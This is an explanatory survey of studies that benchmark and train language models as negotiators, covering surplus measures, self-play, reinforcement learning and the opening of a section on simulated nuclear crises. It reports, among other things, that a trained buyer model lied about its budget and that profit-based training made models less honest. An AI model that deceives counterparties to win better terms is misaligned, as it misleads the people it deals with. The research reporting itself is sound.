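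The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. A high rate is good only where a deal can benefit both sides. If the buyer would pay at most 50 and the seller needs at least 60, a good negotiator walks away. The measured rate also depends on how accurately software detects deals in the transcripts. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a much smaller gap between two models after correcting for detection errors, with success rates of about 97% and 93.3%.

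The share of surplus shows how well each side did within a deal. Suppose a buyer values a camera at 100, the seller's cost is 40 and they agree on a price of 55. By the formula that Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, use, the buyer's share is

$$\frac{\text{value} - \text{price}}{\text{value} - \text{cost}} = \frac{100 - 55}{100 - 40} = 75\%$$

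and the seller gets the other 25%. Oh and colleagues also measure how far the buyer moved the seller from the opening price towards the cost. If the seller opened at 90, the buyer won back 35 of the 50 in between, or 70%. If the seller opened at 140 and still settled at 55, the figure would be 85%, although the buyer would be no better off. This second measure therefore flatters buyers who face exaggerated openings.

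A price above 100 or below 40 would leave one side worse off than no deal. Economists call a deal individually rational if neither side would have done better by walking away. Accepting a deal that is worse for the model than walking away is an error under any bargaining style, at least when the model's only goal is its own profit.

When a deal covers several items, the two sides can also miss a trade that would help both. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, in *The Price of Thought*, give an example with one book, two hats and two balls:

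| Value of each item | Book | Hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Player B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Hakimov and colleagues score a split by taking the most points one player could still gain without the other losing any, dividing that by the most points either player could get, and subtracting the result from 1. If A takes the book, a hat and a ball, A gets 5 points and B gets 2. This split scores 0.4 because B could still gain 6 points without A losing any, and the most either player could get is 10. Swapping A's book for B's ball raises A to 9 points and B to 7, and the new split scores 1.

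Some deals are worth less the later they close. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player values a deal at 90% of what it would have been worth one round earlier. If the camera sale closes in round three, both sides' gains shrink to 0.9² = 0.81 of their original size. The buyer's gain falls from 45 to 36.45 and the seller's from 15 to 12.15, so together they keep 81% of the surplus. If the buyer is in a hurry and has a factor of only 0.4, its gain falls to 7.2 and the two sides together keep 32%. The price is still 55, so a measure that ignores time would still show the buyer getting 75% of the surplus.

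### What the early chat models got wrong

The first benchmarks tested chat models from before o1. LLM-Deliberation, which Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2023, tested models in negotiations with several parties and several issues. According to the review by Albayaydh and Zhao, GPT-4-class models could reason about these negotiations without being given examples, and the ability carried over to variants of the game. A later attempt to reproduce the benchmark raised the concern that results change with the model and software configuration.

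In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena, where models haggle over a price, divide a pot or exchange resources. They found little strategic variety and a strong anchoring effect, in which the first number mentioned pulls the final price towards it. A model could also improve its result by pretending to be desperate. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues found that models frequently accepted dominated offers, which are worse than another option they have. For example, a camera seller who accepts 35 has accepted a dominated offer if they would be 5 better off walking away.

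Oh and colleagues, whose scores cover a longer run of chat models, tested GPT and Gemini models as buyers in nine simulated markets, including a monopoly and a market with dishonest sellers. Their score has a maximum of about 3 and combines the buyer's share of surplus, the movement from the opening price and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. On this measure, OpenAI's chat models did not improve as buyers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 1.26 and closed 88.5% of its deals, while GPT-4o averaged 1.25 and closed 83.9%.

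GPT-4o mini also made a mistake that is rare among people. As the buyer in one negotiation, it offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and finally went back to $480. The seller knew from the first offer that the buyer would pay $480, so the lower bids were not credible.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Hakimov and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning directly in October 2025 by running the same games with reasoning on and off in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items like the one above. They exchange up to five messages each, then separately submit requests for the items they want, and both get nothing if the requests conflict. In Air Balloon Survival, the players have to agree on which items to keep within a weight limit. In Clean Up, they rearrange objects on two grids until the grids match. Both players are copies of the same model.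 The score is the share of games that reach a valid end, multiplied by the quality of the results.

| Average score out of 100 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 scored 31.4 points higher and cost almost four times as much to run. The paper's abstract lists this gain as 31.4%, but it is about 51% of the original score. Llama scored lower with reasoning on, but the reasoning version is a separate model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so other effects of that training may have contributed to the drop.

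Much of GPT-5's gain in Deal or No Deal came from fixing a clerical error. Without reasoning, it often agreed on a split in conversation and then submitted a different one, such as the other player's half or the complete set of items. This ruined 23 of the 38 English games that the paper lists for it, compared with two of 39 when reasoning was on. The published counts allow the same division as in chess, between finishing properly and playing well:

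| GPT-5, English games with a valid ending | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted requests were compatible | 13 of 37 | 36 of 39 |
| Compatible requests gave the best possible result | 8 of 13 | 28 of 36 |

The share of games with the best possible result therefore rose from 22% to 72%. Improved compatibility alone would have raised it to 57%, and improved deal quality alone to 27%. Thirteen deals are too few to measure the change in quality well, but the change in compatibility is far too large to be luck.

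Claude 4 rarely made this mistake even without reasoning, and reasoning raised its English score in Deal or No Deal only from 90.1 to 94.4. Reasoning helped much more in the balloon game, where its score rose from 26.2 to 83.8. That game involves adding up weights and values for as many as 35 items, so the gain may come more from better arithmetic than from better bargaining.

Reasoning also affected what models revealed. Without it, GPT-5 mini told its partner its exact values in nine of the 20 English games in which each player tried to get the most for itself. With reasoning on, it never did so in those games but still did in 17 of the 20 games with a shared goal. This looks like better judgment, because openness helps when players share a goal. Claude 4 with reasoning never gave exact values, even in the shared-goal games.

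Changing the language revealed further problems with following rules. Nemotron completed every German game of Deal or No Deal with reasoning off but none with reasoning on, because it then always wrote its final proposal in English.

All the games reward a good joint result. In the competitive version of Deal or No Deal, a player who takes nearly everything can still get full marks, as long as no better trade remains. The balloon game favours balanced outcomes, and Clean Up has no conflict of interest. The gains are therefore good evidence that reasoning helps two copies of a model complete a deal, but they provide little evidence about whether either copy would get better terms from someone else.

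### Loss-making deals and the price of delay

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used a harder problem from supply-chain economics, in which a shop and its supplier negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier 30 and sells in the shop for 60. The shop knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. The prompts gave both sides the profit formulas and both discount factors, and the talks could last up to ten rounds. Each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total.

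The reference is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the players also correctly update their beliefs about each other after every move. In the table, "value" is the share of the best possible joint profit.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Value before delay | Value after delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
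| Mid-tier models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

Models in the upper two tiers now almost never make deals at a loss. In the baseline tier, GPT-4o mini did so in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model of the three. The two models without reasoning are also the oldest, so Liang and Xu don't claim that reasoning alone explains the difference.

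In 79% of the loss-making deals, the shop paid more than it could expect to earn. Expected revenue is easy to overestimate because the shop can't sell more than it ordered, however high demand is. Suppose the shop orders 40 units to sell at 60 each, and average demand is also 40. If demand follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10, the shop will sell only about 36 units on average and take in about 2,160. A shop that multiplies 40 by 60 expects 2,400, so it would agree to pay 2,300 and lose about 140 on average. The prompts told the models to reject loss-making deals, but to do that a model has to calculate expected revenue correctly.

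#### Slow agreement

The flagship models lead the baseline models by almost 8 points when delay is ignored, but they lose that lead when it is counted because they take longer to agree. Qwen3-Max took an average of 3.75 rounds, and counting the delay cut its share of the possible value from 98.7% to 50.8%. GPT-5.2 settled in 2.68 rounds and kept 76.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, settled in 2.45 rounds and kept the most, 79.3%.

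These losses depend on the discount factors the researchers chose, which remove between 10% and 60% of a player's gain each round. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so a real company might lose almost nothing to delay. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figure as a stress test. Still, the models were told the penalties and could have settled sooner. They did settle faster when both factors were 0.9, taking 3.39 rounds compared with 4.02 without discounting. More reasoning effort also led GPT-5.2 to settle faster and keep more value after discounting, without significantly changing the value before discounting or how the two sides divided it.

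The delay arose partly because the suppliers used their opening offers poorly. In the equilibrium, the supplier opens with an offer that only a shop with high demand would accept. A refusal then reveals that demand is low, and the shop's counteroffer ends the negotiation in round two. The models instead opened at 60.5 units on average, almost exactly midway between the two levels of demand. Such an offer suits neither type of shop and reveals less about the shop's demand.

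The models also took too little advantage of an opponent's impatience. When only the shop was in a hurry, the theory predicted that it would get about 13% of the surplus, but it got 40%. When only the supplier was in a hurry, the shop got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. Either a preference for even splits or a failure to recognise bargaining power could explain this pattern equally well.

### Anchoring in newer models

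Anchoring persists even though newer models are better at arithmetic and make fewer clerical errors. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the NegotiationArena games in December 2025 with six current models. They called these frontier models, though GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are not reasoning models.

For the anchoring test, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro negotiated 100 sales with each other, as did copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The seller's cost varied at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. The researchers rescaled each price so that 0 stood for the seller's cost and 1 for the buyer's value. The rank correlation between the opening and final prices, where 1 means that both put the sales in the same order, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

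These correlations probably overstate the bias. If a seller always opened at 50 and settled at 45, the opening price could not explain any differences in the final price, but the rescaled prices would still be strongly correlated because both depend on the same cost and value. An opening price also gives the buyer some information about the seller's cost, so it is reasonable for the buyer to consider it.

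A stronger test changes only the seller's opening price. Oh and colleagues did this with three older models, from Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, as buyers of a camera. Lowering the opening price from $550 to $520 reduced the average final price by $5 to $15. This is clearer evidence of anchoring, but only in older models. The rerun by Ríos and colleagues makes it likely that newer models still anchor, but it can't show whether the effect has weakened, because they did not test the older models the same way.

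They also found a simpler weakness in how sellers choose their opening price. Claude and Gemini tended to open at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever their cost. A seller with a cost of 39 who opens at 50 can earn at most 11, even if the buyer would have paid 80 and the surplus was 41.

The same habit may explain another result. When Ríos and colleagues varied the surplus from 10 to 90, the seller did better when the surplus was small and the buyer did better when it was large. The advantage shifted from seller to buyer at a surplus of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. The researchers suggest that each model has its own estimate of what the item is worth. But a seller that doesn't know the buyer's value, and opens at about the same round number every time, will automatically leave more for buyers who value the item highly.

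### Why self-play hides relative strength

Many of these results come from self-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself. If the buyer's share is $b$, the seller's is $1 - b$, and the model's average over the two roles is

$$\frac{b + (1 - b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

In self-play, a model negotiates against itself, so it averages exactly half of the surplus in completed deals, however well it negotiates. Self-play can reveal missed deals, wasted value and a tendency to favour one role, but it can't show which of two models would get more of the surplus when negotiating with the other.

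Liang and Xu also had their three flagship models negotiate with one another, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. The last column averages each model's results across its two roles.

| Share of surplus | As buyer in self-play | As buyer against the other two | As seller against the other two | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% | 57% |
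| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Qwen3-Max got 91% as a buyer in self-play, in large part because the seller was also Qwen3-Max, which sells very poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best against the other two models, but its self-play results were unremarkable because its demanding opening offers met equally demanding replies.

Self-play also hides differences between models from the same company. The buyer's share was similar when GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself (37.9%) and when GPT-5 mini did (41.9%). When the two models negotiated with each other, GPT-5.2's share was 64.8% as seller and 52.3% as buyer. As seller, it held out longer than GPT-5 mini did.

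Mixed contests avoid this problem, but their results depend on which models take part. Ríos and colleagues had each of six models play every model as both buyer and seller, with a seller's cost of 40 and a buyer's value of 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

### One fixed opponent for thirteen models

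*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which removes the effect of differing opponents by giving every model the same simulated one. Formulas determine the opponent's offers from its private limit, urgency and attitude, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. Thirteen models each negotiated the same 1,800 price deals, with reasoning at its highest level for models that had a reasoning setting. The researchers also tested a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

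| | Deals closed when possible | Average share in closed deals | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
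| Simple 30% program | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

The agreement rate no longer separates the newer models. Doubao closed the most deals of any model but had the second-lowest overall share, ahead of only GPT-4o mini, which did worse than the simple program. The overall share is the product of the first two columns. If GPT-4o mini had closed as many deals as GPT-5.4 but on its own terms, its overall share would have been 36%. With GPT-5.4's terms and its own closing rate, it would have been 28%. Closing more deals and getting better terms both contributed to GPT-5.4's 53%, but this comparison is between a small model without reasoning and a much stronger one at full effort.

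The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more informative about judgment because the closing rate barely changed. The overall share rose by 7.5 points because GPT-5.5 got better terms. As in chess, newer models do not always do better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.4 points below Opus 4.6.

In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o mini never struck a deal when no deal could benefit both sides, and it never committed a serious rule violation. This is surprising given its many loss-making deals in the supply-chain study. It probably did better here because the prompt gives its limit as a single number, so it has nothing to calculate. Three much newer models (GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-Plus) did commit serious violations, such as going beyond their own limit, in 1.3% to 2.1% of negotiations.

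#### Using information about the other side

All 13 models got a smaller share in versions of the test where the opponent's messages revealed its attitude than in versions where they gave little away, although a good negotiator should benefit from the extra information. The loss ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points and was statistically clear for nine of the models. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led models to concede too much and threatening ones made their play erratic. The loss shrank when the researchers based the prices on real Amazon products, probably because familiar market prices gave the models a firmer reference point.

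The models also gave estimates of the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude. Every frontier model's estimates stayed equally inaccurate or got worse over ten rounds, even though each offer supplied new evidence. Accurate estimates did not guarantee a good deal either, since Grok 4.20 had the most accurate ones and finished in the middle of the ranking.

To find out what was holding the models back, Zhang and colleagues approximated the best possible strategy against their simulator, then gave some models extra help. Giving them the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden characteristics closed 18% of the gap to that strategy for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When told the characteristics themselves, Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap and even did slightly better than the approximated strategy, but GPT-4o mini closed only about 2% of its gap.

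Telling GPT-4o mini exactly which opponent it faced hardly helped, so its main weakness was in choosing what to do. Opus 4.7 used information very well when it was certain but gained almost nothing from accurate probabilities. Real negotiators rarely get anything better than probabilities, so this weakness would matter outside the simulator. The models' high shares are less certain to carry over to real negotiations, because the simulated opponent follows fixed formulas and can't change its strategy after noticing how a model bargains, as an experienced person might.

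## Training models to negotiate with reinforcement learning

As far as is publicly known, the models in the previous section learned to bargain mainly as a by-product of training on other tasks. In 2026, several research teams trained models on negotiation directly, with a reward based on the deal they reached. A program can calculate this reward from the final price and each side's price limit, so nobody has to judge whether a message was persuasive. The training is otherwise much like DeepSeek-R1's, but the model repeatedly attempts the same sale instead of the same question.

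### Rewarding a buyer for a low price

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer on 802 products with real Amazon price histories and kept another 128 for testing. The buyer was a Qwen3 chat model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the seller was an untrained copy of the same model. Each side knew only its own price limit, and the talks lasted up to six rounds. Every message contained a private thought, a remark to the other side and a formal action, such as an offer. The software blocked the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to profit from that mistake.

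If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on a price $P$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. One test product was a bottle of cologne, with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24:

| Outcome | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|
| Deal at $30 | 0.79 |
| Deal at $56 | 0 |
| No deal | 0 |
| Buyer offers $60 | −1, and the talks end |

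A deal at the full budget earns no more than walking away, so the buyer has no reason to close a deal for its own sake. In some sales, the budget is below the seller's cost. Any deal then exceeds the budget by at least the difference and earns a reward of −1, so the buyer does better to walk away. A reply in the wrong format also loses a full point.

Training took 60 steps. In each step, the buyer negotiated eight times for each of 64 products, making about 30,700 negotiations in all. Liu and colleagues divide the buyer's development into four phases. Before training, the buyer opened close to its full budget, and over the first 12 steps it learned to open much lower. Between steps 12 and 20, its offers became too low. Sellers walked away, the deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising. Between steps 20 and 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and closed more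 deals. After step 30, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of possible deals.

The researchers call the last phase "advanced persuasion", but their evidence for persuasion is weak. In their example, the untrained buyer offers $50 for the cologne and pays its full budget of $56 one round later. The trained buyer offers $10 and says its budget is tight. The seller immediately replies that it can't go below $30, and they settle at that price after the buyer falsely claims it can't pay more. The seller had already named $30 before hearing that claim. Liu and colleagues did not test the buyer's offers without its messages, so the results can't show how much the messages contributed.

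### Held-out products and unfamiliar sellers

Each buyer in the table negotiated four times for each of the 128 test products, against the same seller model as in training.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed when possible | Share of surplus in closed deals | Over-budget offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
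| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 84.4% | 42.9% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |

In this test, the trained model earned 1.9 times the reward of GPT-5.4 at high effort, although the paper's conclusion puts it at more than double. The two models reached deals at almost the same rate, so the lead came from better prices. Better rule-following accounts for a small part of the 0.75-point gain from training, since over-budget offers reduced the untrained buyer's reward by about 0.10 points per negotiation.

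The trained buyer's lead does exceed a factor of two when the seller is GPT-5.4 at high effort, which the buyer had not faced in training. The trained buyer's reward dropped to 0.408, and GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer dropped to 0.182. The trained buyer also closed only 75% of the possible deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. However, the paper also reports 0.408 as the trained buyer's share of the surplus. If that share covers only closed deals, as the paper defines it, the trained buyer's reward should be no more than about 0.31. The same correction would lower GPT-5.4's reward to 0.17 and the trained buyer's lead to 1.8 times. If the share instead counts failed talks as zero, the published rewards could be correct.

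Liu and colleagues also told the original seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly every offer. The trained buyer scored 0.695, 0.499 and 0.117 against these sellers, respectively. GPT-5.4 scored 0.380 against the begging seller. Its other scores differ between the main text and the appendix (0.126 or 0.227 against the insulting seller, and −0.001 or 0.026 against the unyielding one), but the trained buyer was well ahead in either case. All three sellers were the training opponent with a different prompt, so these tests show that the buyer can cope with a change of tone but are weaker evidence of how it would handle a different negotiator.

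### How the reward can favour bad deals

In the same month, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) reported much less success with reinforcement learning in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They first built a harness that separates binding offers from conversation, because a price in a message might be an offer, a hint or a reference to the market. Models use one command to make an offer, another to accept or reject one, and a third to send free text.

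In this harness, each of five models negotiated as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings covered the same 600 sales, and in 200 of those no price could benefit both sides. The table covers the other 400 and counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Overall share of surplus | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
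| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers have an advantage here because they name the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made concessions faster than any other seller and closed 95.6% of its deals. As a buyer, o3 sometimes gained from other models' errors. For example, GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss 11.5% of the time when no deal could benefit both sides. The prompts advised every model to open aggressively, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model applied that advice. The gap between o3 and GPT-4.1, which were released in the same week, again suggests that reasoning training helps, although Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason and was the weakest buyer.

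Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model as a buyer include tests against o3-mini, which it had not met in either stage:

| Qwen3 8B as buyer | Deals closed with GPT-4.1 | Share in those deals | Overall share against GPT-4.1 | Overall share against o3-mini |
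|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.5% | 22.4% | 12% | 6% |
| After imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 28% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 20.4% | 14% | 8% |

Imitation more than doubled the model's overall share, but reinforcement learning then removed most of the gain. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward, which gave up to 1.5 points for working commands and consistent offers, plus the model's share of the surplus if it made a deal. Walking away and making a deal at a loss both added nothing, so the model had no reason to avoid the loss. Liu and colleagues' rule would have deducted a full point for an over-budget offer.

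This flaw explains the loss-making deals well. When no price could benefit both sides, the 8B model as seller agreed to a deal 4.0% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%.

That explanation accounts less well for the lost surplus, because the reward was still higher for a better price whenever a profitable deal existed. Bergemann and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning taught the models to put closing deals ahead of getting good terms. The 14-billion-parameter seller fits this account. It closed 49.3% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 after imitation training and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. But the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus halved while its closing rate stayed the same. Training settings might be part of the reason. In *Do Small Language Models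 Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) nearly quadrupled one small model's gain by tripling the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

Reward design also limits which goals a model can learn. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller facing three buyers earns 0 for selling at cost, 1 for selling at the list price and −1 for breaking the rules. It earns no extra reward for selling above the list price, even if one of the buyers would pay more.

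A reward based only on profit also reinforces successful lies, such as the cologne buyer's claim about its limit. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that training on profit made models better at bargaining but less honest, as rated by another language model. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the deals favoured the seller, and the two sides' combined gains fell below those of the untrained pair. A higher share of the surplus after such training can therefore reflect a change in disposition as well as better judgment.

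### Simulating the opponent before each offer

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that improved negotiation results without any training. It is for a model that meets the same opponent repeatedly. Before each offer, a helper model reads the record of earlier talks and summarises the opponent's habits. The negotiating model comes up with five strategies and writes a message for each. The software then simulates the rest of the talks for every message, with the helper playing the opponent, and sends the message that led to the highest simulated profit.

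The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two positions in each of two games, a price negotiation and an exchange of resources. In 11 of these 12 comparisons, the method beat every alternative they tried, though often by less than the margin of error. Switching on the model's own reasoning mode was much less reliable, lowering the average reward in four of the eight comparisons where it was available, although most of those drops were small enough to be chance.

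When a model carried out the same procedure within one long chain of reasoning, it also did worse than the full method in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The models could evidently perform each step, since the full method used the same models, but they combined the steps better when outside software organised the work.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent in these games. The proof covers very strange ones, such as an opponent that agrees only after hearing a particular sentence, but they found a milder version of the problem in practice. They gave the models seven prompts, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational" ones, and none did best against all the others. A buyer that has learned fixed habits from one seller has the same problem when it meets another.

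Opponent simulation is a change of harness, so a fair comparison across generations has to use it for every model or for none.

### Undeveloped skill or practice with one seller

A small model overtook GPT-5.4 after 60 training steps, which suggests that general training leaves much of a model's negotiating ability undeveloped. The faults that training removed were often simple. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model's opening offers averaged 95.6% of its limit before training, and 62% of its opening messages gave away the limit or mentioned a budget. After training, its opening offers averaged 36.1% of the limit. Larger models also miss easy gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a seller, got 48% of the surplus when both sides knew each other's limits but only 29% when it alone knew both, even though knowing more than the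 buyer should have helped it.

But the trained buyer had also practised about 30,700 times against the seller model used in the main test, while GPT-5.4 had not. The trained buyer may have learned how much this particular seller concedes. The 128 test products were new, but they came from the same data as the training products, and the negotiations followed the same six-round format. Liu and colleagues tested the buyer against only one other seller model, GPT-5.4. The trained buyer kept its lead in that test, which is good evidence that some of its skill transfers, but it failed to close a quarter of the possible deals.

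Tabacof and Joglekar's October study is a stronger test of transfer. They trained four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 to sell contracts with seven to ten terms, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini as buyers. They then tested the sellers against two new buyers, GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A deal scores between 0 and 1 depending on how good the terms are for the seller, and failing to reach a deal scores −0.3.

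| Seller | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4, 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.50 | – |

Every size improved, so the training carried over to new buyers. The trained 12-billion-parameter seller beat both frontier models, but before its training it already scored as high as they did. Its win over them is weak evidence of how much the training added.

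Training can raise a model's average score without helping as much against new opponents. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another copy of the smallest model at ten times the original learning rate. Its average score rose, but mostly because of negotiations with Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers. It scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Claude, while the gap for the other versions of this model was between 0.03 and 0.08. It is less certain whether training helps with new subjects. Two of eight trained versions showed a clear gain on used-car sales, which the training didn't include. Each version had only 128 car negotiations, so the test could easily have missed small improvements in the other six.

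Some evidence suggests that strategic training can carry over to quite different games. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a pair of word games, using an algorithm that accounts for how the other player will adapt. They report better results on a separate set of multi-player games. But neither word game involves bargaining, and Liu and colleagues did not test their buyer as a seller or in any other game.

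An easy further test would be to describe the trained buyer's tactics to GPT-5.4. The prompt already told every buyer to get the lowest possible price, but it didn't advise opening at a small fraction of the budget. If that advice closed most of the gap between the two models, the small model would have learned a useful habit that larger models can adopt immediately. The test could also give GPT-5.4 a record of the seller's past negotiations, as in the simulation method, to make up for its lack of practice. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Tabacof and Joglekar tested their trained models against people, who might refuse to deal with a buyer that opens at $10 for a $70 product.

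These results also make future jumps in negotiation scores harder to interpret. Direct training raised the small Qwen model's share in closed deals by 60 percentage points, far more than the 7.5-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in TERMS-Bench, although the two tests differ. If a developer added bargaining to its training tasks, its next model could improve much more than earlier generations did. Extending a trend line through that jump would treat a one-time change in training as a steady rate of progress.

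## Crisis and nuclear simulations

Researchers who put language models in charge of imaginary states mostly record what the models do, because no program can work out whether a government was right to back down in a crisis. Negotiations are easier to score, since a program can calculate what a seller earned from a deal.

### How a simulated crisis runs

The software assigns each model a state to lead and describes the state's armed forces, its leader's character and its dispute with another state. On every turn, the model reads a record of events so far and chooses an action, either from a list or in its own words. A set of formulas, or another language model acting as referee, then works out the consequences. The simulation ends after a fixed number of turns, or earlier if one side meets the designers' conditions for victory.

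The list is usually an escalation ladder. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described one with 44 rungs in 1965, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adapted it into 30 actions. The table shows ten of them, with the values Payne uses to score them. Payne shows the models only the names and descriptions.

| Value | Action | Description |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | Unconditional withdrawal with reparations |
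| 0 | Return to start line | All forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| 3 | Initial diplomatic pressure | Formal protests |
| 50 | Limited military probing | Border incursions and reconnaissance flights |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | Full-scale assault |
| 125 | Nuclear signaling | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
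| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Aiming at major cities and demanding surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

The right rung depends on values that experts don't share. Suppose a state can either give up a disputed territory, at a cost of $L$, or escalate. If it escalates, the other side yields with probability $p$ and otherwise fights a war that costs $W$. Escalating has the lower expected cost when

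$$(1-p)\,W < L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{L}{W}$$

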